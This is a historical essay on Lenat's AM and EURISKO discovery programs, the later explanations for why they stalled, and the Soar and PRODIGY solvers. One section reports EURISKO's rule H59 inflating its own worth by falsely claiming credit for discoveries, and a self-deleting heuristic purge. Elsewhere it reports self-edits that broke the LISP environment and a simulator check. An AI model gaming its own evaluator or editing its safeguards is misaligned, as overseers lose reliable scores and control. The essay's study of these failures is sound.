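The test for potential relevance has to be quick, because EURISKO uses it to discard most rules before running the thorough test. The records provide data for other rules to learn from. EURISKO also uses them to detect new rules whose quick test takes longer than the thorough one, which happened many times.

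As Lenat added more kinds of slots, the average piece of code in a rule shrank from 60 lines to 3. AM's old operations then began to produce a high percentage of good rules again. Lenat created most of the new slots to handle code that recurred across rules. For example, many rules printed a message at the end, so he moved those commands into a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and left out the details they had in common.

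EURISKO could also propose new slots. One of its rules applied when a slot held about three times as many entries as the average slot. When the frames for microchips had dozens or hundreds of entries under "Parts", this rule led EURISKO to split that slot into separate ones for gates, doped regions, wires and so on.

It isn't always clear whether EURISKO or a person came up with a slot. Lenat and colleagues credit EURISKO with the IfSimulating slot, which they say replaced a test that many rules had in common. This conflicts with Lenat's 1983 paper, which lists the same slot among the concepts that people added by hand for a war game, apparently some weeks before the work on chips began.

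### One rule and its failed variant

Lenat's best example of EURISKO improving its own search begins with a rule called H12, which EURISKO had used many times. Another heuristic was that operators with many successes are worth generalising. Heuristics count as operators, so EURISKO added generalising H12 to its agenda.

Several heuristics proposed ways to do this. One replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test with OR. The new rule, H12′, passed its quick test much more often but passed the thorough test no more often than H12 had, and the quick test took about as long as before.

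Suppose H12's quick test let through 10 tasks out of 100, and the thorough test accepted 5 of them. If H12′ let through 60 and the thorough test still accepted 5, EURISKO would run 50 more thorough tests for nothing. (These numbers are made up.)

EURISKO deleted H12′ and then wrote several rules that would have prevented it:

- Never replace AND by OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
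- Never change the main connective in a slot.

A single failure couldn't show which of these rules was right, and most were probably too sweeping. EURISKO therefore followed each rule only some of the time and recorded in detail how well it worked. In the end it kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

AM could not have done this. The gain was in the search for heuristics itself, which is what recursive self-improvement requires, but it was probably small. Lenat doesn't report how common the forbidden changes were. If they made up one in twenty attempts, skipping them would save about 5 percent of the attempts.

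Rules about rules also take a lot of work to test. EURISKO could judge a new mathematical concept by looking for examples of it, but to judge a new rule it might have to use the rule to make a dozen concepts and test those. Lenat estimated that this took about ten times the effort.

### Mathematics again

EURISKO started with the same set theory as AM, and with fifty heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat had worked with the mathematician Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, one of the designers of GPS, to condense the 243 into fifty. EURISKO repeated many of AM's results and made somewhat fewer awful concepts.

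With number theory included, the program had about 200 mathematical concepts. In roughly 500 hours it considered another 1,000 and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected those 200 agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot, four of them for heuristics only. That works out to one new heuristic for every 45 hours of computing, but EURISKO spent only about a quarter of its time trying to make heuristics and slots. If that share held throughout the run, each of these 18 discoveries took about seven hours.

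One of the new heuristics came from experience with factorisation. EURISKO could multiply numbers quickly, but finding all the ways to factorise one was so slow that looking for a better method first would have saved time. The new heuristic was that a search for a fast algorithm is usually worthwhile if an inverse function will be used even once. Lenat thought the program would have run better with this rule from the beginning. For factorisation, though, he replaced the slow algorithm by hand.

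The rule about inverses is useful well beyond number theory. EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked when it reached prime pairs. Lenat thought mathematicians might have left little to find in those fields, or the representation might have been too rigid.

A simulation of biological evolution gave a better result. EURISKO bred simulated animals whose features changed from one generation to the next, and found that some changes worked well together. For example, when an improved animal was worse at defending itself, it was often better at sensing predators. EURISKO turned such patterns into rules, so that a change in one feature made a change in the other more likely. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. Lenat compared the search with and without these heuristics.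 He gives no figures, but reports that the animals improved quickly under the rules and hardly at all under random changes.

### A chip design from symmetry

James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had helped develop chips with several stacked layers of silicon. Hardly anybody knew how to design circuits for them, so there were no experts whose heuristics Lenat could have copied.

In the first experiment, EURISKO combined regions of semiconductor and electric fields. It soon produced the standard transistor and the diode, which was unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the vocabulary so that these devices had short descriptions.

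They then switched to a simpler model, in which a device is a stack of equal tiles. Metal tiles carry voltages, n-doped and p-doped tiles carry current, and a channel tile can connect two doped tiles on opposite sides of it. A metal tile directly above or below the channel acts as a switch. The channel then connects two n-doped tiles when the voltage on the metal is high, and two p-doped tiles when it is low.

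At first EURISKO combined tiles with little guidance and made a device every 0.9 seconds. Later it used about a hundred heuristics to choose combinations, which slowed it to one device every 30 seconds. Lenat and colleagues report that the share of good devices rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10. The average computing time per good device fell from two and a half hours to five minutes, so the heuristics made the search about 30 times as productive.

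The figures are rough. Elsewhere, the same article gives the unguided hit rate as below one in a billion. A thousand hours at 0.9 seconds per device yields only four million devices, too few to measure such a rate. Lenat later gave a rate of one in 500 for plausible candidates. The early success also depended on one heuristic, which made devices more symmetric and produced six exceptionally valuable ones among the first twelve. One of the designs was an inverter that Gibbons had already invented.

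The main new design came from applying the same idea repeatedly. The basic switch has one metal tile above the channel. Adding another below makes it more symmetric, and the n-tiles are then connected if either metal tile is high. A version with p-tiles connects them if either metal tile is low. EURISKO also found that one channel tile can have n-tiles on two opposite sides and p-tiles on the other two. With metal above (A) and below (B), the full device behaves like this:

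| A | B | n-tiles connected | p-tiles connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | no | yes |
| low | high | yes | yes |
| high | low | yes | yes |
| high | high | yes | no |

The third column is the logical function OR, and the fourth is NAND, which is false only if both inputs are true. The device computes both at once, with two currents crossing in the same channel. In large stacks, neighbouring devices share tiles, so each needs only one tile of each kind. Gibbons made working examples in April 1982, and EURISKO used the device as a building block in later designs.

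The heuristics for chip design included general ones that EURISKO had used in other fields, such as looking at extreme cases. Lenat and colleagues don't say whether the program or a person first wrote the rule about symmetry. The gain shows how much a good rule can help a search, but it may not have come from self-improvement.

### Editing its own code

EURISKO also worked on LISP, the language it ran on. Lenat gave it frames for 200 common LISP functions and for about half of its own functions, so it could record how they behaved and try to change them.

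Two of these functions, EQ and EQUAL, test whether objects are equal. EQ checks whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, which is fast, and EQUAL checks whether their contents match. For example, two separate copies of the list (a b c) are EQUAL but not EQ. EURISKO compared examples and correctly conjectured that any two expressions that are EQ are also EQUAL.

A heuristic then suggested putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster, because a flaw in the LISP system had made it slow when both arguments were the same object. The system's programmers fixed the flaw, so the gain could not be repeated.

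EURISKO already had a general rule that if one function can often stand in for another and uses fewer resources, it should replace the other wherever possible. From this it derived a narrower rule, to use EQ instead of EQUAL where that works, and tried such replacements in its own code. These occasionally improved the code. But Lenat had written it with some care, so most replacements of EQUAL with EQ introduced bugs, and most replacements of EQ with EQUAL were useless.

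EURISKO learned from this by forming a class of functions that are fast but dangerous, and a rule about removing conditions from an AND. The rule was that dropping a condition is likely to work only if the conditions are independent, so that no later one needs an earlier one to make sense. But EURISKO also found a way to overwrite data that LISP itself relied on, which wrecked the environment it was running in.

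Another of EURISKO's edits broke the chip program's check on the edges of a device. The program then treated the last column of tiles as if it were next to the first column turned upside down, and reported that a certain design was a memory cell. The design would work as one if it were twisted and its ends joined to make a Möbius strip, but chips could not practically be made that way. The mistake took some effort to find because the report was correct for the circuit the program was simulating.

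EURISKO could change how it found concepts and rules, but its results were worst when it changed its control code, which chose a topic, a task within it and then a rule to run. Lenat had represented this code as concepts so that EURISKO could improve it. He writes that such changes had "always resulted in bugs", and attributes this to the program's poor mastery of programming and of learning.

### The fleet tournaments

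EURISKO is best known for winning a war game. In Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, each player designs a fleet of spaceships for up to a trillion credits, and the fleets then fight. The outcome depends mostly on the design. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters, such as armour, engines and weapons.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, kinds of damage and a few heuristics for running a simulation. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had recommended a similar fleet based on a calculation, and most human players brought one.

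EURISKO changed a fleet's design, simulated a battle and looked for differences between winner and loser. It made rules that would have favoured the winner and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules survived, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. At first the changes were random, but EURISKO soon found that more ships, smaller ships and more armour were better. Its most general rule was to move a parameter almost to an extreme. By the time of his 1983 paper, Lenat put the total at 1,300 hours of computing. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives about 10,000 battles. That would average just under eight minutes each, within the 2 to 30 minutes Lenat reports.

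The final fleet had 96 ships, and 75 of them were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, twenty enemy ships sank about 15 of them in the first exchange and lost five. After four exchanges, one enemy ship was left against 46.

The fleet also had a lifeboat, a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. In one simulation, a ship like this had survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was wrecked. If the main fleet was losing, the lifeboat could hold off the enemy while the other ships withdrew for repairs, and the battle could start again. EURISKO also designed a ship to destroy enemy lifeboats, but no other player had brought a lifeboat.

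Lenat won the national tournament in San Mateo over the July 4 weekend of 1981, though he had never played the game before. Several opponents resigned early, and in the final he only had to explain the tiny ship. The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one other entrant had worked out much of what EURISKO found.

Lenat intervened in the search about every 12 hours of computing, when he went through the results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also did part of the evaluation himself. In 1982 he and his colleagues wrote that EURISKO had undervalued the lifeboat, so they had made sure that the fleet included one.

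The later contests are better evidence about the loop, because the rules changed and EURISKO could reuse what it had learned. For a regional tournament in February 1982, the organisers announced a dozen changes a few days ahead. Monetary damage now decided the winner, and a battle lasted at most forty exchanges of fire. EURISKO applied its rule about near-extremes and designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defence, so losing one cost little. Its fleet had forty of these ships, one for each exchange. The fleet took two days to design, compared with about a month in 1981, and it won the tournament.

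For the national tournament that July, the organisers banned repairs in battle, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless. EURISKO produced a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, too late for the program to find a good fleet from scratch.

The heuristics evidently helped, although by then Lenat also had the simulator, the 146 concepts and his own experience of the game. EURISKO's designs had little to do with naval warfare. For example, one of the game's rules reduced the crew of a damaged ship to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first time the rule applied, 100 people remained, which was still enough to run the ship.

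### What others could check

The 1981 win is well documented. petedavies, a player who looked into the tournaments about 35 years later, had the fleet's specification from a Traveller magazine of the time. The version in collins355's forum post, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, matches Lenat's description. It has 75 armoured missile ships costing about 13 billion credits each, for a total of 977 billion of the trillion-credit budget.

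Lenat is the main source for other parts of the story, and his papers differ on small points, such as whether the 1981 tournament had six rounds or seven. petedavies hadn't found the 1982 fleet, and the accounts he had seen disagreed on whether the tournaments used special rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he won again in 1983. The threat presumably came after October 1982, when Lenat revised his 1983 paper, because in that paper he was still looking forward to the 1983 contest.

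It's harder to say how much EURISKO's heuristics contributed in 1981. A program without any rules about rules could also have made random changes to a reasonable fleet and kept whichever fleet won. Lenat argued that there were far too many possible fleets for a systematic or random search, but he doesn't report trying this method. Since he used a computer to simulate thousands of battles and many opponents probably did not, the win alone is weak evidence that EURISKO's more unusual parts helped.

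For decades, outsiders couldn't examine EURISKO's code. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat kept it to himself and later said he had no copy. White_Flame found it in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death had ended the password protection. Another programmer has since run it with almost no changes. A working copy doesn't by itself confirm the tournament story, which also involved choices Lenat made over a month.

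### Two rules that attacked the system

EURISKO rated the worth of its heuristics on a scale up to 1,000. One of the first it made, H59, rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but couldn't see at first why the rule rated so highly. When they monitored it, they found that after other rules produced a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing.

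This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. He had designed EURISKO to have as small a fixed core as possible, but had to enlarge it to keep the evaluator working.

Like the ships with 101 people on board, H59 satisfied the letter of a scoring rule without doing what the rule's designer intended. This was a legitimate way to win the tournament, because the score was the goal. EURISKO's worth values, however, were only supposed to indicate which rules were useful, and H59 made them misleading.

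The other failure occurred during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", when EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the deletions stopped because EURISKO happened to delete it among the first. If it had been deleted later, EURISKO might have lost many good heuristics first.

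### How far the loop went

EURISKO went through a self-improvement loop. It found heuristics, used them to find better designs, and sometimes used them to find further heuristics. But most of its known successes did not build on one another in one long sequence.

The faster EQUAL and the trick with the crew were one-off discoveries. Later chip designs reused the NAND/OR device, but it didn't make EURISKO better at finding heuristics. The rule about near-extremes improved the solver itself and was useful in at least two later tournaments. It helped EURISKO design fleets under new rules, though there is no sign that it helped find another general rule of that kind.

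Only a few gains improved the search for improvements. These included the ban on replacing AND with OR and the rule that made a stricter version of itself. New slots could also improve the search, because they kept rules short enough to change safely. This was probably the most important gain, but Lenat achieved much of it himself while reducing the pieces of code from 60 lines to 3.

None of this shows whether EURISKO's progress was speeding up. Lenat reports eleven heuristics from 500 hours of mathematics, but not how many came in the first hundred hours and how many in the last. He also didn't give the original and the improved program the same improvement task and compare what they found. A fair comparison would also have required him to stop removing bad rules every morning, or to remove them equally well for both programs.

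## Why AM and EURISKO stopped: the explanations since 1983

AM ran short of good ideas after about an hour of computing. EURISKO had no such clear stopping point. By September 1984, when Lenat started another project, EURISKO had won tournaments and designed a chip component but had not improved itself into something much more capable.

Researchers still disagree about why AM and EURISKO stopped. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI discussion list, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations from Lenat alone. In his thesis, Lenat blamed a lack of new heuristics. Later he blamed the representation, and by 1987 a lack of everyday knowledge. Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations.

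### Short definitions and long rules

Lenat worked out the explanation based on representation with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), they discussed why AM's method had succeeded with mathematical concepts but was so hard to use on heuristics.

On their account, AM was really a program that wrote small LISP programs by composing functions, dropping arguments, replacing one function with another or removing a recursion. This worked because LISP is closely related to mathematics, but Lenat pointed out that LISP is not as closely related to heuristics.

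Random changes are also less likely to produce a useful rule when the code is long. A hypothetical rule that generalises any concept with fewer than five examples, written as a page of LISP, has to fetch the concept, count its examples, compare the count with five, check how much time is left, build a new definition, store it and print a message. A random change will probably hit the code for fetching, storing or printing, and the rule will then crash or do nothing. If the comparison has its own slot, a program can change "fewer than five" to "more than fifty" and get a different rule that makes sense.

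As a remedy, Lenat spread each rule over many slots, which kept the pieces of code short. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because he changed the suspected cause and the results improved. But he gives no count of good and bad rules before and after the change. The new format also included much of what he had learned about heuristics in the meantime, so the change did more than shorten the code.

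The remedy also had to be repeated, because rules stay short only if there is a suitable slot for each thing they have to express. When Lenat added three heuristics for running simulations, he needed two new kinds of slot for them. Of the seven useful kinds of slot that EURISKO produced in mathematics, three were for checking whether a function was closely related to a constant, to the identity function (which returns its input unchanged), or to the function EURISKO had made it from. Such functions came up so often that rules needed a standard place to check for them. A solver that looks for heuristics in new fields therefore also has to keep extending its representation.

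Dietterich doubted that the representation mattered much. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts led into a space dense in interesting mathematics, so almost any search would have found some. He pointed out that AM very rarely changed the code of a definition. Weimin Shen, at Carnegie Mellon University, had developed a set of operators that never touched the internal form of the starting concepts. Applied by brute force, these operators rediscovered addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squares, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, among others.

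Dietterich expected brute force to need only polynomially more computation than AM's guided search. If, for example, it needed the square of the number of tasks, AM's run of 200 tasks would become 40,000, which would take 200 hours at 18 seconds each. That is slow but feasible. If the number of tasks grew exponentially instead, even a much faster computer would have made little progress.

Shen's result weakens the case for LISP, but it has a weakness similar to that of AM's own results. A person developed the operators knowing which concepts AM had found, and that choice may explain the density. Dietterich's list of rediscoveries also doesn't include primes. A rare operation can still be important. AM got from equality to "Same-size" by removing a condition from a definition, and it got numbers from "Same-size".

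A dense space could also explain why AM stopped. If good concepts are common near the starting point and rare further away, the same operations will produce fewer of them as the program moves outwards. Dietterich was testing his hypothesis when he wrote but had no results yet.

### What the thesis left out

One can ask how much AM had done before asking why it stopped. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, used AM as an example of the wider problem of researchers building impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs contained. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

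Many of Ritchie and Hanna's questions concerned differences between the rules in the thesis and the program that ran. The thesis lists some 243 heuristics. Lenat had often written several cooperating heuristics as one piece of code, so by his own count the program had about 150, some of them very big. They also asked where AM kept its rules for suggesting new tasks. Lenat answered that the place had changed from month to month. In one arrangement, all these rules were in a single list, and AM ran the whole list whenever the rating of its best task fell below a threshold.

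Another puzzle was a condition that began "After trying to…". A rule normally has no access to what other rules have tried. In AM it did, because the program kept a detailed trace of its work on the current task and went through the rules twice.

Lenat conceded nearly all of these details. He agreed with the call for better reporting, though he wished his two critics had picked another program. But he maintained that the thesis had described AM's control structure correctly and that the complicated parts were in the rules.

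The most obscure passages dealt with how AM wrote and tested small pieces of LISP, which Lenat considered a fundamental source of its power. He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming. In the thesis he called some of this code "hacks", which could suggest that he had written it to produce particular discoveries. Lenat said the word referred only to knowledge about writing code in Interlisp, the LISP dialect he used, and not to specific mathematics.

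That may well be true, but readers of the thesis could not check it. If writing code was as important as Lenat thought, he had described one of the most important parts of AM poorly. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later guide to the literature, says in his defence that the informal pseudocode in the thesis led critics to misunderstand the program.

Lenat and Brown's published answer was the journal version of their paper, which directly followed Ritchie and Hanna's article in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They emphasized representation and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries "really resides". The question was fair, because AM's user had supplied most of the names and some faster algorithms.

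Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO, sharpened an earlier explanation by arguing that Lenat himself connected AM's bags of Ts with the idea of all collections of a given size when he named them "Numbers". But AM went on to add and multiply the bags correctly, and would have done so whatever they were called.

The faster algorithms are a more serious issue for self-improvement. By supplying one for factorisation, Lenat removed an obstacle that would otherwise have remained. AM might still have reached the primes without it, but would have had less computing time left for later work.

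### A loop that can use its own results

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986), whose own program was called Cyrano, describes Lenat and Brown's analysis as correct but incomplete. By his count, multiplication was only one step of code away from AM's starting concepts, and the operation that finds divisors was five. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. AM's achievement was to define concepts such as numbers and primes, which it then used to decide where to look and what to treat as interesting.

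A good representation at the start is therefore not enough, because the program must also be able to work on the concepts it adds. *Discovery Systems*, a second paper by Haase (1987), states this as a closure condition: whatever a program uses to form concepts must accept as inputs the concepts the program has formed.

One of AM's rules that met the condition was to define the overlap of two classes if some but not most members of one also belong to the other. Applied to even numbers and squares, it gives the even squares 4, 16, 36 and so on. These are again a class of numbers, so the same rule can compare them with the multiples of 3, and the overlap then begins with 36 and 144. Haase credits this rule with the discovery of primes, as an overlap between factorisations and pairs. (In the trace that Lenat and Harris printed, AM found them by looking for numbers with very few divisors.)

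CANONIZE, the operation that gave AM its numbers by finding a standard form for lists of the same size, did not meet the condition. Haase found that AM used it only this once, and he thought the way Lenat had written it made that unavoidable. CANONIZE could recognise only a few relations, those revealed by simple changes to a list, such as replacing, reordering, adding or deleting elements. In a bag of Ts, all the elements are already the same, so replacing or reordering them changes nothing, and CANONIZE had few relations to find.

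Remainders are an example of what AM was missing. The relation "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3" puts 2, 5 and 8 in one group, whose natural standard form is the remainder, 2. If AM had considered this relation, CANONIZE would have needed a function that takes the Ts that represent a number and removes three at a time until fewer than three are left. Adding one T changes the remainder, but adding three doesn't, so the relation probably fits none of the simple patterns that CANONIZE knew.

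Haase designed Cyrano to build the groups themselves. For example, it forms the class of all lists with five elements and can treat this class as an object. Operations on the lists carry over to the classes. Joining any list of two elements to any list of three gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. The program can then look for groups among the numbers as it did among the lists, which could lead it to arithmetic with remainders.

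Feeding a program's results back in as inputs makes the search much larger. With AM's 115 starting concepts and a single way of combining two of them, there are 115² = 13,225 combinations. If all of these are added to the original 115, the next round has about 178 million. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of these, so it still needs heuristics to choose among them.

Haase's diagnosis of CANONIZE is the most specific of the explanations and is convincing for that one operation. It doesn't explain why AM as a whole slowed down, because several of AM's other rules could work on their own results. AM could even compose the composition operation with itself. This satisfies the closure condition, which gives the program new material to work on, but most of the resulting concepts were useless. EURISKO had a related problem, since many of its "new" concepts were equivalent to ones it already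 had.

Haase expected the search to become less effective as the number of concepts grew, and thought a program would eventually have to examine and change its own search methods, as Lenat had intended with EURISKO. His alternative, Cyrano, was also unfinished. In 1987 he still described arithmetic with remainders as something it would discover once it had made enough progress.

### Too little knowledge to begin with

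Lenat later moved away from the explanation he had given with Brown. He wrote *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist known for expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow kind of problem. They thought AM and EURISKO had probably had enough methods but had known too little at the start. They had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations, but wrote that it had turned out to be neither.

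They reasoned that people and programs learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so the more they know, the faster they learn. A program that knows very little may never get going, like a campfire that burns out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. In their sketch, the rate of discovery rises with the amount known, but all existing programs knew so little that they were on the nearly flat left end of the curve.

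If this claim is right, a recursive self-improvement loop can look like a failure for a long time and then speed up once it has enough knowledge. The early failures of AM and EURISKO would then be poor evidence about what a better-informed program would do.

Their best evidence that knowledge helps came from Dendral, an expert system that Feigenbaum had helped build in the 1960s. It works out how the atoms of a molecule are connected. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures it had to consider fell as it used more sources of information:

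| Information added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Heuristics for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 |

The rows before the last one together reduce the search by a factor of about 40, and the last row reduces it by more than a million. Part of this gain came from additional data about the molecule, since nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives information about the arrangement of its atoms. The rest came from very specific knowledge of how to read those data.

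Neither shows that AM needed to know about everyday life. To support that claim, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed what they called the Breadth Hypothesis. They argued that when people run out of specific knowledge, they fall back on general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit may think of leaks and blockages in water pipes. They called it a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the value of specialist knowledge.

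The histories of AM and EURISKO give only limited support to the explanation that they stopped because they lacked common sense. AM got stuck on prime pairs, where it would have helped to know that every prime except 2 is odd. That is a fact about numbers, and everyday knowledge, such as how water pipes work, would not have replaced it. In the war game, lacking common sense even helped EURISKO. Lenat wrote in 1983 that this lack left the program with few preconceptions about good fleets, while most human designers followed rules that hold in real life.

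On the other hand, EURISKO did contain the most general search methods as rules, such as generating candidates and testing them, and few of these produced anything useful. It needed more specific rules and a source for them. Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument is strongest here, although what EURISKO lacked could have been specialist knowledge.

Lenat had already begun to act on this view in September 1984, when he and Mary Shepherd started Cyc at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. They wanted to write down the facts that newspaper writers assume everyone knows. According to White_Flame, Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply knowledge to EURISKO's discovery engine.

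Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. People would first enter a broad stock of knowledge by hand. The program would then learn faster by reading, and once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would do its own research. They estimated that the first stage would take fewer than a million frames, 200 person-years of work, $50 million and about a decade. For one estimate of the number of frames, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia-style articles by 30 frames each. For another, they assumed that a person stores four memories an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000.

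The estimate soon grew. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) reports that Cyc had about half a million entries, with plans for ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again, or about 50 million, by the end of 1994. An entry may be smaller than a frame, however. Lenat expected that at roughly that point it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own than to continue by hand, and he half jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994.

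The switch did not happen in 1994, and people continued to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand for decades. The programs that eventually had broad everyday knowledge were language models, which learned from large amounts of text without the hand-built stock of knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought must come first.

### The recovered programs

Before 2023, outsiders could test these explanations only by rebuilding the programs from Lenat's descriptions, as Haase did. Since then they have also had the original code, which White_Flame tracked down through a remark in Lenat's thesis. Lenat, in that remark, named the files TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6 and invited readers to "steal AM".

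The AM files date from about 1977, according to white-flame in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. AM originally ran on a PDP-10 with 256k words of core memory, and Interlisp took up more than half of that. EURISKO is easier to try because a programmer called seveno4 has published a copy for Medley Interlisp, a revived version of Interlisp, with instructions for loading and running it. Users can set the amount of output on a scale from 0 to 100.

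These repositories provide code and instructions but no experimental results, so they aren't yet evidence for one explanation over another. They do let readers check some of the claims directly. Ritchie and Hanna's questions are the easiest to check, because anyone who reads Interlisp can compare the rules in the thesis with the files.

The other explanations need experiments. To test Dietterich's view, one could replace AM's choice of tasks with a random or exhaustive one and count how many good concepts still turn up. To test Haase's, one could give AM his version of CANONIZE and see whether it reaches remainders, which the original AM never did. To test the knowledge explanation, one could add facts about primes to one copy of AM and the same number of everyday facts to another. If only the copy with facts about primes got past prime pairs, that would be evidence against the need for broad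 knowledge, at least in this field.

AM is probably a better subject for such experiments than EURISKO, because EURISKO's results in the war game depended partly on which rules Lenat removed each morning. Lenat also published a list of the tasks from one of AM's best runs, so anyone who gets AM running again can first check whether it still finds the primes.

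## Problem solvers that learn from their own solutions, 1983 to 2019

EURISKO made new rules by altering old ones, and most of the work was finding out which were good. In the same years, other researchers built solvers that derived new rules from problems they had just solved. A rule derived this way is as reliable as the knowledge behind it, so the solver doesn't have to test it on new cases first. But the rule may still not be worth keeping, because the solver spends time checking whether it applies.

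### Soar and choices that become problems

Allen Newell, one of the designers of GPS, returned to general problem solving in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) presents their program as an architecture for general intelligence, meaning fixed machinery that should support any kind of problem solving once somebody adds knowledge. Like GPS, Soar searches by applying operators to states. Its knowledge consists of rules, some of which express preferences, such as that one move is better than another.

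Soar makes each decision in two phases. First, every rule whose conditions hold adds its conclusions, including preferences among options, until no rule has anything to add. A fixed procedure then evaluates the preferences. If they single out one option, Soar takes it. If they are incomplete or contradictory, Soar has reached an impasse, and resolving it becomes a subgoal for the same solver with all its rules. Work on the subgoal can reach another impasse, which creates a further subgoal.

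When a subgoal produces a result, Soar stores a new rule, or "chunk", that gives the same result directly. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) proposed this as a general learning mechanism, and it was the only one Soar had.

The Eight-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 frame, is a simple example. The following position is made up, but the scoring comes from the version used in the experiments in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990).

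```
Now        Goal
1 2 3      1 2 3
8 6 4      8 _ 4
_ 7 5      7 6 5
```

Before learning, Soar can move tile 8 down or tile 7 left, but it has no rule for preferring either move, so it reaches an impasse. In the resulting subgoal, it gives a move a plus if the tile reaches its place in the goal, a minus if the tile leaves that place, and zero otherwise. Moving tile 7 gets a plus and moving tile 8 gets a minus, so Soar prefers to move tile 7.

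To learn from this result, Soar traces back which facts about the position led to it: where the gap is, where tiles 7 and 8 are, and where those two tiles belong. It drops tiles 1 to 6, which played no part, and replaces the particular tiles and cells with variables. Under the new rule, if one tile next to the gap belongs in the gap and another is already in its place, Soar prefers to move the first.

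After Soar has learned the new rule, tile 7 is in its corner, the gap is in the middle of the bottom row, and tiles 5, 6 and 7 can move. Tile 6 belongs in the gap and the other two are in place, so the rule ranks moving tile 6 above moving either of them. Soar moves tile 6 without creating a subgoal, and the puzzle is solved.

The rule has already helped with a choice it wasn't learned from. It can also apply inside subgoals, so what Soar learns on its main task can speed up its deliberation about other choices, a connection GPS lacked.

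However, the rule only repeats what the scoring would have recommended. Solving the Eight-puzzle sometimes requires temporarily moving a tile out of its place, and a rule learned from this scoring would steer the solver away from such moves just as the scoring does, only faster. A learned rule can even make solutions worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect* that once a rule supplies a solution, the solver may miss a better one that its original search would have found.

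On a fixed set of problems, Soar also eventually stops learning, reaching a fixed point much like the compiler that compiles itself. Each chunk prevents the impasse it came from, so Soar learns nothing new from a problem once it has a rule for every choice in it.

### Rules from proofs in PRODIGY

PRODIGY, a solver that Steven Minton and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University, used means-ends analysis, as GPS did. At each step it chose which point in the search to continue from, which goal to pursue, which operator to use, and which objects to apply it to. It learned control rules for selecting, rejecting or preferring options in any of these choices.

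The solver uses explanation-based learning. It takes a single example and uses its stored knowledge of the subject and of its own workings to prove why a choice succeeded or failed. It then keeps only the conditions that the proof needed.

Suppose blocks A, B and C lie on a table, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. PRODIGY can only move a block that is clear, meaning it has nothing on top. If it starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again to move B, which undoes a goal it had reached. The proof that this happens uses the two goals, the fact that B is not yet on C, and the rule that only clear blocks can move. It doesn't depend on the names of the blocks or on anything else on the table. PRODIGY can therefore learn that whenever x should be on y and y on z, and y isn't on z yet, it should prefer to put y on z first.

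This is the same mistake as putting on shoes before socks. PRODIGY could work out the right order from one bad attempt, whereas a program that learned by comparing examples would need enough of them to rule out that colour or position mattered. The rule favours one order but doesn't forbid the other, since some conflicts between goals are unavoidable. When PRODIGY could prove that an option would fail, it learned to reject it outright.

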